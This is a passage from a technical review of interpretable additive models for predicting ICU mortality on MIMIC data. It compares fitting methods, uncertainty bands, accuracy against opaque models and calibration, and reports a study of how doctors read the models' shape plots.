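| EBM | 0.834 | 0.812 | 61 | 45 |
| XGBoost, single splits | 0.835 | 0.815 | 74 | 70 |
| Fused lasso | 0.834 | 0.812 | 63 | 65 |
| Splines | 0.828 | 0.814 | 73 | 51 |
| Logistic regression | 0.793 | 0.785 | 0 | 27 |

Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based methods overall, partly because they can show sudden changes that splines blur. On the MIMIC data, the recovery scores support that advice for single-split XGBoost but not for the EBM, which did worse than splines on both databases. The AUROC scores did not reveal the EBM's weaker recovery. On MIMIC-III, the EBM and the fused lasso had the same AUROC, but their recovery scores were 20 points apart.

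The same experiment gives less reason to trust the blood-pressure dips. When the true curve was a smooth spline, the tree methods still drew a drop at 175 and an abrupt jump at 225. At least some of the steps in their original plots could therefore come from the way trees divide the data. A dip that appears only in tree-based plots is a reason to look at the patients around that value, but by itself it is weak evidence of a treatment effect.

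Different methods can also agree on a misleading curve. In the 2024 experiment, all three additive models showed a steep rise in the risk of death between a GCS of 13 and 14, although the risk should fall as the score rises. When the researchers replaced the 24-hour average with the GCS from the last 144 minutes of the day, the curves fell steadily. The odd shape came from using the 24-hour average, so changing the fitting method would not have fixed it.

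### When variables share an effect

Variables that overlap raise a further problem, since methods can disagree about which curve an effect belongs to. The GCS is the clearest case. The total $T$ is the sum of the eye, verbal and motor scores, $E + V + M$. For any number $c$,

$$f_T(T) + f_E(E) + f_V(V) + f_M(M) = \left[f_T(T) + cT\right] + \left[f_E(E) - cE\right] + \left[f_V(V) - cV\right] + \left[f_M(M) - cM\right].$$

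The extra terms cancel, so the model on the right makes the same predictions as the one on the left. Suppose that in the first model each point on the total lowers the log-odds of death by 0.2 and the three component curves are flat. Setting $c$ to 0.3 gives a second model in which each point on the total raises the log-odds by 0.1 and each point on a component lowers them by 0.3. In both models, gaining one point for eye opening lowers a patient's log-odds by 0.2. But a doctor who looked only at the total curve of the second model would think that becoming more alert raises the risk of death. Centring the curves does not solve this, because it fixes their average height but not their slope.

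This can happen with real data. Van Ness and Udell's MIMIC-III benchmark model used the total alongside all three components, and in the three sets of example values they list, the total equals the sum of the components to within rounding. The trading is limited in their data because 52% of patients have no recorded total, compared with about 18% for each component. For patients without a total, only the component curves can respond to changes in consciousness, so the algorithm has some basis for choosing how to split the effect among the curves. The 2024 experiment avoided the problem by using the total alone.

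Most overlaps, such as the one between the three blood pressure variables, are looser, so moving part of an effect from one curve to another changes the predictions slightly. If the change is smaller than the noise in the data, the fitting method still determines the split. Chang and colleagues tested this by altering the EBM so that each new tree used whichever variable reduced the error most, instead of taking the variables in turn. On MIMIC-III the AUROC fell only from 0.812 to 0.807, but the altered version concentrated its predictions in fewer curves. Taking the variables in turn lets the model assign part of an effect to a weaker variable before a stronger, correlated one accounts for all of it.

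A flat curve can therefore mean that a variable has no association with the outcome, or that another variable's curve includes its effect. On records of criminal defendants from the COMPAS dispute, the altered EBM's curve for race was almost flat, while the ordinary EBM showed a much larger effect, though the two models had nearly the same overall accuracy. A flat curve could similarly mislead someone checking a mortality model for ethnic bias.

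Van Ness and Udell handle strong correlation by selecting fewer variables. Their software gives each variable a gate between 0 and 1 and penalises open gates during training. In one MIMIC-III model, this cut 757 candidate variables to 12. The remaining curves are easier to interpret because there are fewer curves between which effects can shift, although they may include some effects of the discarded variables.

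*InstaSHAP*, whose small example of a missing variable appeared earlier, offers a different remedy. In ordinary training the model always has every variable. In InstaSHAP training, the algorithm repeatedly hides a random set of variables, and the curves for the visible ones alone have to match the best prediction possible from those variables. In symbols, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\Big(F(x;S) - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x_i)\Big)^2\right],$$

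where $S$ is the visible set and $F(x;S)$ is the prediction based on that set. The constant is left out for simplicity. The probabilities for choosing $S$ come from the Shapley value, the rule for sharing credit on which SHAP is based. If two variables are exact copies, ordinary training is indifferent between giving the whole effect to one, giving it all to the other, or any mixture. Training with hidden variables splits it evenly.

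The paper tests this on 30 features from MIMIC, with five models trained in the ordinary way and five trained with variables hidden. Average accuracy was 91.1% for ordinary training and 91.3% for InstaSHAP, whose curves varied less from run to run. The accuracies are hard to interpret because the paper describes the outcome only as "hospital outcomes" and doesn't report how common it was. If it was death in hospital, predicting survival for everyone would score about 88% to 90% at MIMIC's usual death rates, so both sets of models may be only a few points better than that. An AUROC for each would have been a better test.

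The steadier curves are the more useful finding. They are consistent with the explanation that ordinary training divides the effect shared by correlated measurements differently from run to run, although the MIMIC test does not isolate that cause. Steadier curves are not necessarily more accurate. Splitting an effect evenly between two copies of a measurement is a sensible convention, but it cannot show which of two correlated measurements is closer to the cause of death.

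### What the uncertainty bands cover

Many plots of shape functions include a shaded band, usually made by refitting the model on resampled data and shading the range in which most of the resulting curves fall. Agarwal and colleagues instead draw every curve from a set of networks as a semi-transparent line, so disagreement appears as a blur. Both the bands and the lines tend to spread out where there are few patients, for example at extreme blood pressures, which is a useful warning.

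A narrow band shows that the same procedure gives similar curves when repeated on similar data. It does not account for the choice of method. If a spline smooths over a real step, it will do so in every refit, and the band will be narrow around the wrong shape. Chang and colleagues found that splines were overconfident where data were scarce. Resampling records from one Boston hospital also cannot show how the curve would differ at other hospitals, or reveal errors in how the team calculated a feature, because those errors are present in every sample.

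The width also depends on how the software calculates the band. The dnamite package trains five models by default, each on a different split of the same training data, and shades a confidence interval for their average. The splits share many of the same patients, so the models differ less than models trained on new patients would. Because the interval is for an average, it narrows as more models are trained, even without new data. The band applies to one value at a time, so a 95% band around the age curve has at best a 95% chance of containing the true value at age 70, and a lower chance of containing the whole true curve.

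Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, derived intervals for a modified EBM that need no repeated refitting. An ordinary EBM adds each new tree to a running total. Theirs keeps a running average. If $t_b$ is the tree fitted to a variable in round $b$, and $\lambda$ is now the learning rate, then

$$f_b = \frac{b-1}{b}\,f_{b-1} + \frac{\lambda}{b}\,t_b.$$

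As the rounds continue, each point on the curve converges to a weighted sum of the training outcomes, with weights $r_1, \dots, r_n$ that the algorithm can calculate. If every outcome contains independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, that point has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{r_1^2 + \cdots + r_n^2}$. The 95% interval extends 1.96 of these standard deviations on either side, after a rescaling that two of the method's three versions need. When the algorithm works with bins instead of individual records, the computation for each interval does not depend on the number of patients.

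In tests on artificial data with 5 to 20 variables, nominal 95% intervals from 250 bootstrap refits of an ordinary EBM contained the right value only 29% to 51% of the time. The new intervals contained it about 95% of the time and took a ninth to roughly a quarter as long to compute. But they were five to seven times as wide, and the modified EBM's predictions were less accurate.

The comparison may make the bootstrap look worse than it is. The ordinary EBM's typical error stayed between 0.51 and 0.58 however many variables there were, which would make sense if most of the error was random noise in the outcomes. Bootstrap bands are meant to cover uncertainty about the fitted curve, not that noise.

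The new method is not ready for mortality models because its theory covers continuous outcomes with constant noise. Fang and colleagues leave yes-or-no outcomes, such as death, to future work. The theory also requires that the true curves have no sudden jumps and that the variables do not overlap too closely. A model with the GCS total and all three components would have difficulty meeting the last condition, and its curves are among those that most need a reliable band.

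## Accuracy against opaque models on MIMIC mortality prediction

Different methods of fitting an additive model produce different curves but rank patients almost equally well. Unlike these models, an opaque model can let the effect of one variable depend on all the others. On MIMIC, this flexibility usually gives the best opaque model an AUROC about 0.01 higher than that of the best plain additive model when both receive the same features. Adding a few pairwise terms to the additive model can close much of this gap.

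### Two comparisons on MIMIC-III

Hegselmann and colleagues tested their GA2M on the 48-hour benchmark and compared it with the results Harutyunyan and colleagues had published for the same task. The benchmark's best model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent neural network that processes the readings in time order and updates a running summary of them.

| Model | Features | AUROC (95% interval) | AUPRC (95% interval) |
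|---|---|---|---|
| GA2M | 714 | 0.872 (0.853–0.889) | 0.533 (0.478–0.586) |
| LSTM | Time series | 0.870 (0.852–0.887) | 0.533 (0.480–0.584) |
| Logistic regression | 714 | 0.848 (0.828–0.868) | 0.474 (0.419–0.529) |
| GA2M shown to doctors | 34 | 0.850 (0.830–0.868) | 0.456 (0.402–0.511) |

With all 714 features, the GA2M matched the LSTM. Its pairwise terms contributed very little. Hegselmann and colleagues trained them for only ten rounds to limit computation, and the model did best on the validation data after the first round. Its score of 0.872 is therefore close to what 714 separate curves can achieve without pairwise terms.

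However, the version cut down for doctors to review scored only about the same as logistic regression using all the features. The results show that an additive model can predict as well as a recurrent network, but they don't show that one small enough for doctors to review can do so.

The intervals in the table are wide because the test set contained only around 400 deaths. Their overlap is weak evidence about whether one model is better than another, since every model scored the same patients. A paired comparison is much more precise. It resamples the patients many times and recalculates the difference between two models each time, so unusually difficult patients affect both models alike. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita, 2026) used this method on a MIMIC-IV test set of similar size, 3,038 stays,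 and measured a difference of 0.011 in AUROC with an interval from 0.005 to 0.018. A similar analysis of the benchmark could probably show whether the GA2M's lead of 0.024 over logistic regression is real. It could also detect a difference of 0.01 between the GA2M and the LSTM if there is one.

Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care*, report the 2024 experiment, on 35,128 MIMIC-III patients, whose feature lists and curves appeared in earlier sections. They tuned every model on the same 465 features. For death in hospital, the AUROC was 0.853 for logistic regression, 0.863 for a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and 0.871 for an EBM without pairwise terms. XGBoost did best, beating the EBM by 0.002 to 0.009 across the study's three tasks (death and two lengths of stay), so its AUROC for death was between 0.873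 and 0.880.

That lead means two to nine more pairs of patients ordered correctly in every 1,000. The gap in AUPRC was larger, at 0.010 to 0.028. This suggests that the EBM lost some accuracy among the patients at highest risk, where a doctor would most want the ranking to be right. With only 11 or 14 features, the EBM trailed XGBoost by 0.001 to 0.010 in AUROC. Against the random forest, it scored higher in three of the twelve comparisons, tied in three and scored lower in six.

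Because the inputs were identical, this experiment measures the accuracy lost by restricting a model to additive form more cleanly than the benchmark does. XGBoost and the random forest also received only summaries, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy a network could gain from the original sequence of readings.

The 0.871 from 24 hours of data and the 0.872 from 48 hours cannot be treated as equal, because the studies used different patients. Bohlen and colleagues point to another team that obtained 0.887 from logistic regression with 24 hours of MIMIC-III data, compared with their own 0.853. The difference of 0.034 between the two logistic regressions is nearly four times the largest gap between the EBM and XGBoost.

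### What a sum of curves can miss

Two variables that each raise the risk of death may not need a pairwise term. In an invented example, the risk is 5% for patients with neither low blood pressure nor high lactate (a sign that tissues are short of oxygen), and 10% for patients with only one of these signs. An additive model would multiply the odds once for each sign and predict 19% for patients with both. If the true risk is also 19%, the model needs no pairwise term.

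Now suppose that the true risk with both signs is 40%, and that each of the four groups contains 1,000 patients. The best additive model has to compromise:

| Low blood pressure | High lactate | True risk | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5% | 3% |
| Yes | No | 10% | 12% |
| No | Yes | 10% | 12% |
| Yes | Yes | 40% | 38% |

Without a pairwise term, the model gets every prediction wrong and considerably underestimates the risk of death for the least ill patients. But it still ranks the groups correctly, so its AUROC is identical to that of a model with the term. An interaction like this one would show up only in the log loss or in a calibration check on each group.

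An additive model's AUROC falls when an interaction changes how patients rank by risk. In an extreme case, the risk might be 20% for patients with exactly one of two signs and 5% for those with neither or both. Each sign would have no effect on average, so both curves would be flat and the additive model would predict 12.5% for everyone. Its AUROC would be 0.5, compared with 0.67 for a model with a pairwise term.

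Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, ran a continuous version of this test. Their outcome followed

$$y = x_1 - \tfrac12 + x_2\sin(4\pi x_1) + \text{noise},$$

where $x_2$ was 1 for half the cases and −1 for the other half. The two waves cancel on average, and a neural additive model drew an almost straight line for $x_1$, missing the waves altogether.

Vital signs and blood tests probably behave more like the 40% example. Low blood pressure and high lactate are bad signs separately and worse together, so an additive model ranks most patients in the right order of risk. That would explain why leaving out real interactions lowers AUROC so little on MIMIC.

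Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, added pairwise terms to an additive model to measure how much accuracy it loses without them. They used 14,960 MIMIC-III patients, with 2,231 in the test set. Their neural additive model starts by assuming that every network's weights are close to zero. The weights move away from zero only where the data support it, which smooths the curves and switches off variables that contribute nothing.

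To choose pairs, the algorithm looks at how firmly the data fix each network's output weight. Sometimes the data leave two weights uncertain in a linked way, so that learning one would narrow down the other. If the correlation between them is $\rho$, the pair's score is

$$I = -\tfrac12 \ln(1-\rho^2).$$

A high score suggests that a joint term for the two variables could improve the fit, so the algorithm adds one for each of the ten highest-scoring pairs and continues training.

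Adding ten heat maps raised the AUROC from 0.796 to 0.802, closing just over half the gap to LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, which reached 0.806. One heat map showed a higher risk for patients with many white blood cells and few platelets, which fits a known clotting disorder. Another linked slow clotting combined with low oxygen saturation to a higher risk, a finding that Bouchiat and colleagues say needs follow-up studies. Their error ranges come from five training runs and don't account for which 2,231 patients happened to be in the test set, so the gain of 0.006 could be partly chance.

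Adding more pairs does not always improve accuracy. Bouchiat and colleagues also tested an additive model based on Gaussian processes, a flexible method of fitting smooth curves. Its score fell from 0.799 with single curves to 0.717 when they allowed every possible pair, most likely because the model fitted noise. On HiRID, a Swiss intensive-care database, the ten extra pairs made no difference to their neural model.

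Xiong and colleagues compared the widest range of models on a common footing, with these AUROCs:

| Model | Structure | MIMIC-II | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Straight lines | 0.796 | 0.772 |
| EBM | Curves | 0.835 | 0.809 |
| Neural additive model | Curves | 0.834 | 0.813 |
| EBM with pairwise terms | Curves and surfaces | 0.848 | 0.821 |
| Neural additive model with pairwise terms | Curves and surfaces | 0.843 | 0.825 |
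| Neural additive experts | Relaxed sum | 0.847 | 0.825 |
| XGBoost | Opaque | 0.844 | 0.819 |
| NODE, a network of soft decision trees | Opaque | 0.843 | 0.828 |

Replacing straight lines with curves improved scores the most, by around 0.04. Adding pairwise terms raised them by roughly another 0.01, enough to match XGBoost. An ordinary neural network, not in the table, scored 0.835 and 0.815, no better than the EBM on MIMIC-II. The order of the top models means little because Xiong and colleagues report spreads of 0.011 to 0.014 around the MIMIC-II figures.

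Including feature pairs means more plots to check. Even the 17 features in the MIMIC-II dataset that Radenovic and colleagues describe allow 136 pairwise heat maps. A team that wants the extra 0.01 without checking that many plots would do better to pick a few pairs, as Bouchiat and colleagues did.

### Relaxing the sum

Neural additive experts, the design that Xiong and colleagues propose, allow interactions without any heat maps. Each feature has several small networks, called experts, and each expert draws its own candidate curve. A gate then uses all of the patient's features to decide how much weight each expert gets. The contribution of feature $i$ is

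$$o_i(x) = \sum_{k} r_{ik}(x)\, g_{ik}(x_i),$$

where $g_{ik}$ is the curve of expert $k$ and the weights $r_{ik}$ add up to 1. If the weights were the same for every patient, this would be an ordinary additive model.

In an extreme example, a patient is in danger when exactly one of two signs, low blood pressure or high lactate, is present. Blood pressure could have one expert whose curve treats a low value as harmful and a second whose curve treats it as protective. The gate would choose the first curve when lactate is normal and the second when lactate is high. Xiong and colleagues prove that, with enough experts, the design can approximate any set of pairwise terms as closely as desired.

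Each feature still gets a single plot, but it shows a band between the lowest and highest expert instead of a line, so the printed plots are no longer enough to calculate a patient's risk. If the band for a temperature of 35 °C ran from −0.2 to +0.9, a doctor would know only that the contribution lies in that range. Finding the exact value would require the gate, which depends on every feature at once.

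A penalty on disagreement between experts controls how far the model departs from a plain sum. To measure the departure, Xiong and colleagues calculate how much of the variation in each feature's contribution comes from that feature's own value, then average over the features:

$$\text{additivity} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[o_i \mid x_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(o_i)}.$$

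A plain additive model has an additivity score of 1. On Californian house prices, the recommended penalty of 0.1 gave a score of 0.56. Raising the penalty to 100 brought the score to 1, but the typical prediction error rose from 0.451 to 0.582. Xiong and colleagues used the penalty of 0.1 in their main experiments on every dataset, so the predictive result of 0.825 on MIMIC-III may come from a model that is far from additive. An EBM with pairwise terms reached 0.821 and can still be plotted exactly.

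### Networks for the original time series

Opaque models could have a further advantage if they used the readings themselves instead of summaries, which discard most of the timing. Results differ on whether this helps. In *Benchmarking with MIMIC-IV, an irregular, spare clinical time series dataset* (2024), XGBoost beat both an LSTM and a convolutional network at predicting death. *A Comprehensive Benchmark for COVID-19 Predictive Modeling Using Electronic Health Records* (2022) found the opposite, with recurrent networks performing best on both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV.

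The study by Uddin and colleagues is more informative because they took unusual care with the simpler models. It covers 31,142 first stays of at least 48 hours in MIMIC-IV and predicts death after the 48-hour mark. The models were trained on patients from 2008 to 2016, and two of the test sets contain only later patients. Gradient-boosted trees (as in XGBoost) and logistic regression received six summary statistics for each of 42 variables, plus age and sex. GRU-D, a recurrent network designed for irregular data, received hourly values and the time since each variable was last measured. The team's own graph network received every reading with its exact time.

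| Model | Input | AUROC, 2017–2019 | AUROC, 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | Summaries | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Graph network | Timed readings | 0.900 | 0.896 |
| GRU-D | Hourly values | 0.894 | 0.892 |
| Logistic regression | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.887 |

Even with the timing, both networks were less accurate than gradient boosting on summaries. Logistic regression, the most rigid additive model, was within about 0.02 of the best result. Uddin and colleagues did not include an additive model with fitted curves. It would probably have scored between logistic regression and gradient boosting, since curves beat straight lines by about 0.02 in both MIMIC-III comparisons.

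An earlier version of the same study contained two mistakes, each large enough to create or hide the usual gap between additive and opaque models. The graph network received the total length of the intensive-care stay as an input. Removing this leak, along with a smaller change to how the data were scaled, lowered its AUROC from 0.853 to 0.834. The logistic regression pooled its statistics across different variables, mixing heart rates with oxygen saturations, and had an AUROC of only 0.769.

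Li and Padman (2025), in *Chain-of-Influence*, report a much higher AUROC of 0.950 for predicting death in MIMIC-IV with an attention network, which learns how much weight to give each hour and variable. They used the first 48 hours of data from 65,366 first stays, of which 10.8% ended in death. Uddin and colleagues report the same number of first stays in the whole database, fewer than half of which lasted 48 hours, and their figures imply a death rate of almost 11% for the full group. The *Chain-of-Influence* cohort therefore appears to include the 1,994 patients who died in intensive care within 48 hours, more than a quarter of all the deaths. For those patients, the input can include the final hours of life, which makes the task much easier.

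The paper's reported accuracy of 95% is also inconsistent with its precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.88, which imply 97% when 10.8% of patients die. All four comparison models are neural networks, so the results don't show how an EBM or XGBoost would have performed on the same patients. *TA-RNN-Medical-Hybrid* (2026), a recurrent network for MIMIC-III that accounts for the gaps between readings, is likewise compared with time-aware and sequential models.

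Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge that additive models have no equally natural way to handle a time series. Giving each of the 17 benchmark variables a separate curve for every hour would take 17 × 48 = 816 curves, and neighbouring hours would overlap so much that effects could be shifted freely from one hour's curve to another's. RETAIN, one of the networks that Li and Padman used for comparison, comes closer because it adds up a contribution from each variable at each time. But it uses the rest of the record to set the weight of each contribution, so, as with neural additive experts, the contributions cannot be plotted in advance as single curves.

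### Foundation models for tables

Tabular foundation models are a newer kind of opaque model. Developers train a large network on many artificial tables so that it learns to predict a missing column in tables it has not seen. To use one on MIMIC, a researcher supplies the training patients and a new patient together, and the network returns a prediction without further training. There is no fitted curve to examine, and each prediction depends on the whole table of training patients.

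Results on intensive-care data are mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the foundation model TabICL scored 0.800 on a MIMIC task, below XGBoost (0.819) and LightGBM (0.817). *Tabular Foundation Models for Clinical Survival Analysis via Survival-Aware Adaptation* (2026) had more success predicting when MIMIC-IV patients would die. The C-index used there extends AUROC to survival times by measuring whether patients who die sooner receive higher risks. TabICL scored 0.802 as supplied. After the researchers adapted it for survival data, it scored 0.856, significantly better than the best conventional model tested.

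XGBoost beat TabICL on the MIMIC task, and additive models with pairwise terms (GA2Ms) matched XGBoost in the comparison by Xiong and colleagues. This indirect evidence makes it unlikely that TabICL would beat a good GA2M by a wide margin at predicting death, although only a test on the same patients could settle it. *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025) ran TabICL and a similar model, TabPFN, on emergency and critical-care data, but its only simpler baselines were decision trees, random forests and XGBoost.

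### Calibration

Most of these comparisons measure ranking, so there is less evidence on calibration. Bouchiat and colleagues also report the average log loss, which, like the Brier score, reflects both ranking and calibration. It was 0.264 for their model with single curves, 0.262 with ten pairwise terms and 0.261 for LightGBM. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual outcomes was 76.8% with single curves and 77.0% with LightGBM. The standard neural additive model did worse, with a log loss of 0.274 (76.0%), so the single-curve model was closer to LightGBM than to the other additive model.

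Training choices can do far more damage to calibration than additivity. Uddin and colleagues trained their graph network on batches with roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivors, a common way to make a network pay attention to a rare outcome. Its raw predictions were much too high, missing the observed death rates by 17 to 19 percentage points on average. They corrected this with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, on validation patients and replaces each prediction's log-odds with

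$$a + b \times \text{log-odds}.$$

The average error on the MIMIC-IV test sets fell to between 1.0 and 1.5 points. The Brier scores were then 0.073 to 0.085, slightly worse than gradient boosting's 0.070 to 0.082.

Platt scaling suits additive models particularly well. Applied to a sum of curves, it gives

$$a + b f_0 + \sum_i b f_i(x_i),$$

which is another sum of curves. A team can therefore correct the predicted risks without giving up the plots. As long as $b$ is positive, each curve keeps its shape while the numbers on its vertical axis are multiplied by $b$.

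## Whether doctors can read and judge the curves

The main reason to accept an additive model's small loss of accuracy is that doctors can review its curves. This works only if they read the curves correctly and recognise which ones are medically unsound. Few studies have tested either skill. The most direct test is a questionnaire that Hegselmann and colleagues gave to twelve doctors at University Hospital Münster, using the team's own MIMIC-III mortality model.

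### The Münster questionnaire

All twelve doctors were volunteers from the department of anaesthesiology, intensive care and pain medicine. Four had a scientific background, four were medical specialists and four were residents, who were still training. A ten-minute video explained how a computer learns from past patients, introduced the model, and went through an example with one curve and one heat map. The doctors then answered questions on paper, with interactive versions of the plots on a computer beside them.

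To keep the questionnaire to a reasonable length, a machine-learning researcher and two doctors chose eight of the model's 68 plots:

| Type of plot | Variables |
|---|---|
| Curve, 48-hour mean | Respiratory rate; pH |
| Curve, 48-hour standard deviation | Oxygen saturation; heart rate |
| Heat map, two means | GCS motor score with systolic blood pressure; heart rate with temperature |
| Heat map, mean with standard deviation | GCS motor score with oxygen saturation; inspired oxygen with pH |

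In each row, one plot agreed with medical knowledge and the other contradicted it, in the judgement of the team that chose them.

For respiratory rate, the doctors first read off the contribution for a patient with a mean of 37.93 breaths per minute. They then looked for a rate with a contribution of −0.154. After that they marked four statements yes or no:

- The risk of death increases above 15 breaths per minute.
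- The risk is lowest at around 20 breaths per minute.
- The risk is lower at 35 breaths per minute than at 30.
- The risk is lowest when the respiratory rate is unknown.

Finally, they decided whether they would include the curve in a mortality model, rated how certain they were that they understood it, and wrote what had helped or hindered them. The other seven plots had the same kinds of questions and three to five statements each.

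To answer the questions, doctors only had to read numbers off the axis. They did not have to work out what a contribution means for a patient or add up several contributions for one patient. The wrong axis label, "log10-odds", therefore could not affect their scores. A contribution of −0.154 lowers the odds of death by about 14%, but a doctor who relied on that label would have calculated 30%.

Hegselmann and colleagues wrote the questionnaire themselves because they found no suitable validated one. They tested it on two doctors before the study. The final version was in English, although the participants were German speakers, so some wrong answers may have been language mistakes.

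### Correct answers and confidence

The doctors answered 91% of the questions correctly when reading values off the plots. The specialists made no mistakes, while the doctors with a scientific background scored 89% and the residents 84%. Most errors were rounding problems or slips such as reading the neighbouring bin. Hegselmann and colleagues consider accuracy on this task a very weak indicator of whether a model is interpretable, and included the task mainly to familiarise the doctors with each plot.

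The yes/no statements were a better test. The doctors marked 83% of them correctly, where guessing would give 50%. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about 66% of the answers. By the same calculation, the residents, who scored 78%, knew 56%. The specialists scored 89% and the doctors with a scientific background scored 82%.

The study reports an overall score of 0.83 ± 0.02, with the margin calculated as if the 360 answers were independent. But twelve doctors gave 30 answers each, and some of the statements exclude one another. For example, the risk can't be lowest both at 20 breaths per minute and when the rate is unknown, so one misreading could lead a doctor to get two answers wrong. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger. The gap between specialists and residents is about 13 answers out of 120, which one or two weak readers among the four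 residents could produce.

The doctors did about equally well on plots that agreed with medical knowledge and plots that contradicted it. This is encouraging because, if they had answered from their medical training instead of looking at the plots, they should have done worse on the second kind.

The doctors' median confidence was "Certain", the second-highest of seven levels, yet they got about one statement in six wrong. The group with a scientific background was the most confident, even though the specialists scored higher on both tasks. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate how well they understand such plots. In a real review, one doctor checking all 68 plots, with about four statements for each, would get more than 40 statements wrong at the same error rate. A second reader would presumably catch some of these mistakes.

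### Almost no agreement on which plots to include

The doctors' decisions about which plots belonged in the model were close to random with respect to one another. Hegselmann and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

For yes/no decisions, $D_o$ is the share of pairs of doctors who disagreed about the same plot. $D_e$ is the share expected to disagree after randomly shuffling all 96 decisions among the plots. An alpha of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. The twelve doctors had an alpha of 0.01 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.10).

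For comparison, alpha would have been 0.67 if 11 of the 12 doctors had accepted four of the plots and 11 had rejected the other four. Alpha can be near zero when most doctors agree as well as when they are evenly split. If 11 of the 12 had accepted each plot, alpha would have been about −0.08, because every plot would have had one rejection. Either way, the votes did not reliably show which four plots contradicted medical knowledge.

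Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement. They think the doctors demanded different levels of medical validity. Some accepted many plots and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others accepted only plots that matched what they knew.

The doctors probably differed in which plots they considered medically sound, as well as in how strict they were. If they had differed only in strictness, with six accepting every plot and six accepting only the four sound ones, alpha would have been 0.28, well above the top of the interval. This does not prove that they disagreed about soundness, because alpha could have been near zero with only one or two strict doctors. The team that chose the plots also had trouble deciding which were sound. It eventually counted a plot as contradicting medical knowledge only if it did so clearly and in a range of values that mattered.

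Medical experience did not make the doctors agree in their judgments of the plots. Alpha was 0.21 for the doctors with a scientific background, −0.06 for the specialists and −0.12 for the residents, and all three intervals include zero. The specialists agreed no better than chance, although they read the plots best.

Anyone can check each yes/no statement against the plot, but deciding whether to include a curve requires a standard for what is acceptable. Suppose the respiratory curve dips at 35 breaths per minute. Two doctors could both read the dip correctly and still disagree about including the curve. One might keep it because its overall direction is right, and the other might reject it because breathing faster should not make a patient safer.

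The doctors also had little information for deciding whether a dip like this was noise. Hegselmann and colleagues had built histograms of the patient data for each curve and could have added confidence intervals, but they left both out of the questionnaire to keep it simple. Each doctor also worked alone. Doctors with more information, a shared standard and time to talk might agree more often, but the study did not test this. If a hospital relies on a single reviewer, another doctor would probably choose a different set of curves.

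Agreement among clinicians also varies in studies of other kinds of explanation. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.71 for ten clinicians who rated SHAP plots and other explanations of heart-disease predictions. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, by contrast, no pair of clinicians reached 0.4 on weighted kappa, a related measure for two raters, when judging how understandable and useful three kinds of explanation were. Both studies asked clinicians for their opinions of a display, and agreeing that a plot is clear is probably easier than agreeing that the relationship it shows belongs in a mortality model. Even the 0.71 is therefore weak evidence about agreement on the Münster task.

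### What made the plots hard to read

The most common positive comment in Münster, made nine times, was that the plots were easy to use and interpret. Five comments praised straight-line relationships. The complaints were more specific, and most came from how the team chose to fit or draw the model.

| Complaint | Comments | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps with a weak signal and no sharp borders | 7 | Heat maps and curves shared one risk scale |
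| Risk that fluctuates with small changes in a variable | 7 | Step functions with many bins |
| Bins too small to distinguish or find with the cursor | 5 | Up to 256 bins, with similar numbers of patients in each |
| Odd risks at very high or low values | 5 | Few patients, including outliers, in wide bins |

The algorithm tries to put about the same number of patients in every bin. Where many patients have similar values, as with standard deviations close to zero, some bins become too narrow to draw. The team avoided those bins when writing the questions, so the 91% score doesn't cover the least readable parts of the plots. Where patients are sparse, the bins become very wide, and a few outliers can share one strange risk value. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest using fewer bins, which might also smooth out some of the spikes, and having clinicians set limits for valid measurements.

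Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, measured how much the spikes matter. Their 57 participants were not doctors, but all had passed a short test of reading line graphs, which 26 other recruits failed. They rated the mental effort of 144 shape functions from 1 to 9, without knowing what the variables were. The best predictor was the number of kinks, meaning the peaks and troughs in a curve:

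$$\text{effort} = 1.724 + 1.377\,\ln(1 + \text{kinks}).$$

The formula predicts an effort of 3.9 for a curve with four kinks and 7.1 for one with 50. It explains 86.4% of the variation in the plots' average ratings, though individual readers' ratings will vary more than these averages. A developer could use the formula to find needlessly jagged curves before showing them to doctors. Minimising the predicted effort for its own sake would be a mistake, because the flattest curve, though easiest to read, may leave out a real threshold.

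The complaint about weak heat maps is harder to address. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest giving heat maps their own colour scale, which would make their patterns visible but could also make a negligible interaction look as important as a major vital sign.

Despite the complaints, the Münster doctors answered questions about heat maps roughly as well as questions about curves, but each question concerned a single plot. In a model with pairwise terms, the full effect of heart rate is spread over its own curve and every heat map that includes it, so readers have to combine these plots to see it.

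A small user study in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) suggests that people find it difficult to combine a curve with heat maps. Twenty-five people, ranging from novices to experts in machine learning, answered questions about how the time of day changed a model's predictions of bicycle rentals. They answered 34% correctly with a curve and heat maps, and 54% with separate curves for separate conditions, such as working days and days off. The 13 more experienced participants scored 31% with heat maps, no better than the others. The study did not balance the order of the two formats, so practice may account for part of the difference, and bicycle rentals are very different from intensive care. Even so, the study is a reason not to take the Münster result as evidence that doctors can follow a variable's effect through a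 whole GA2M.

### Four experts and a strange consciousness curve

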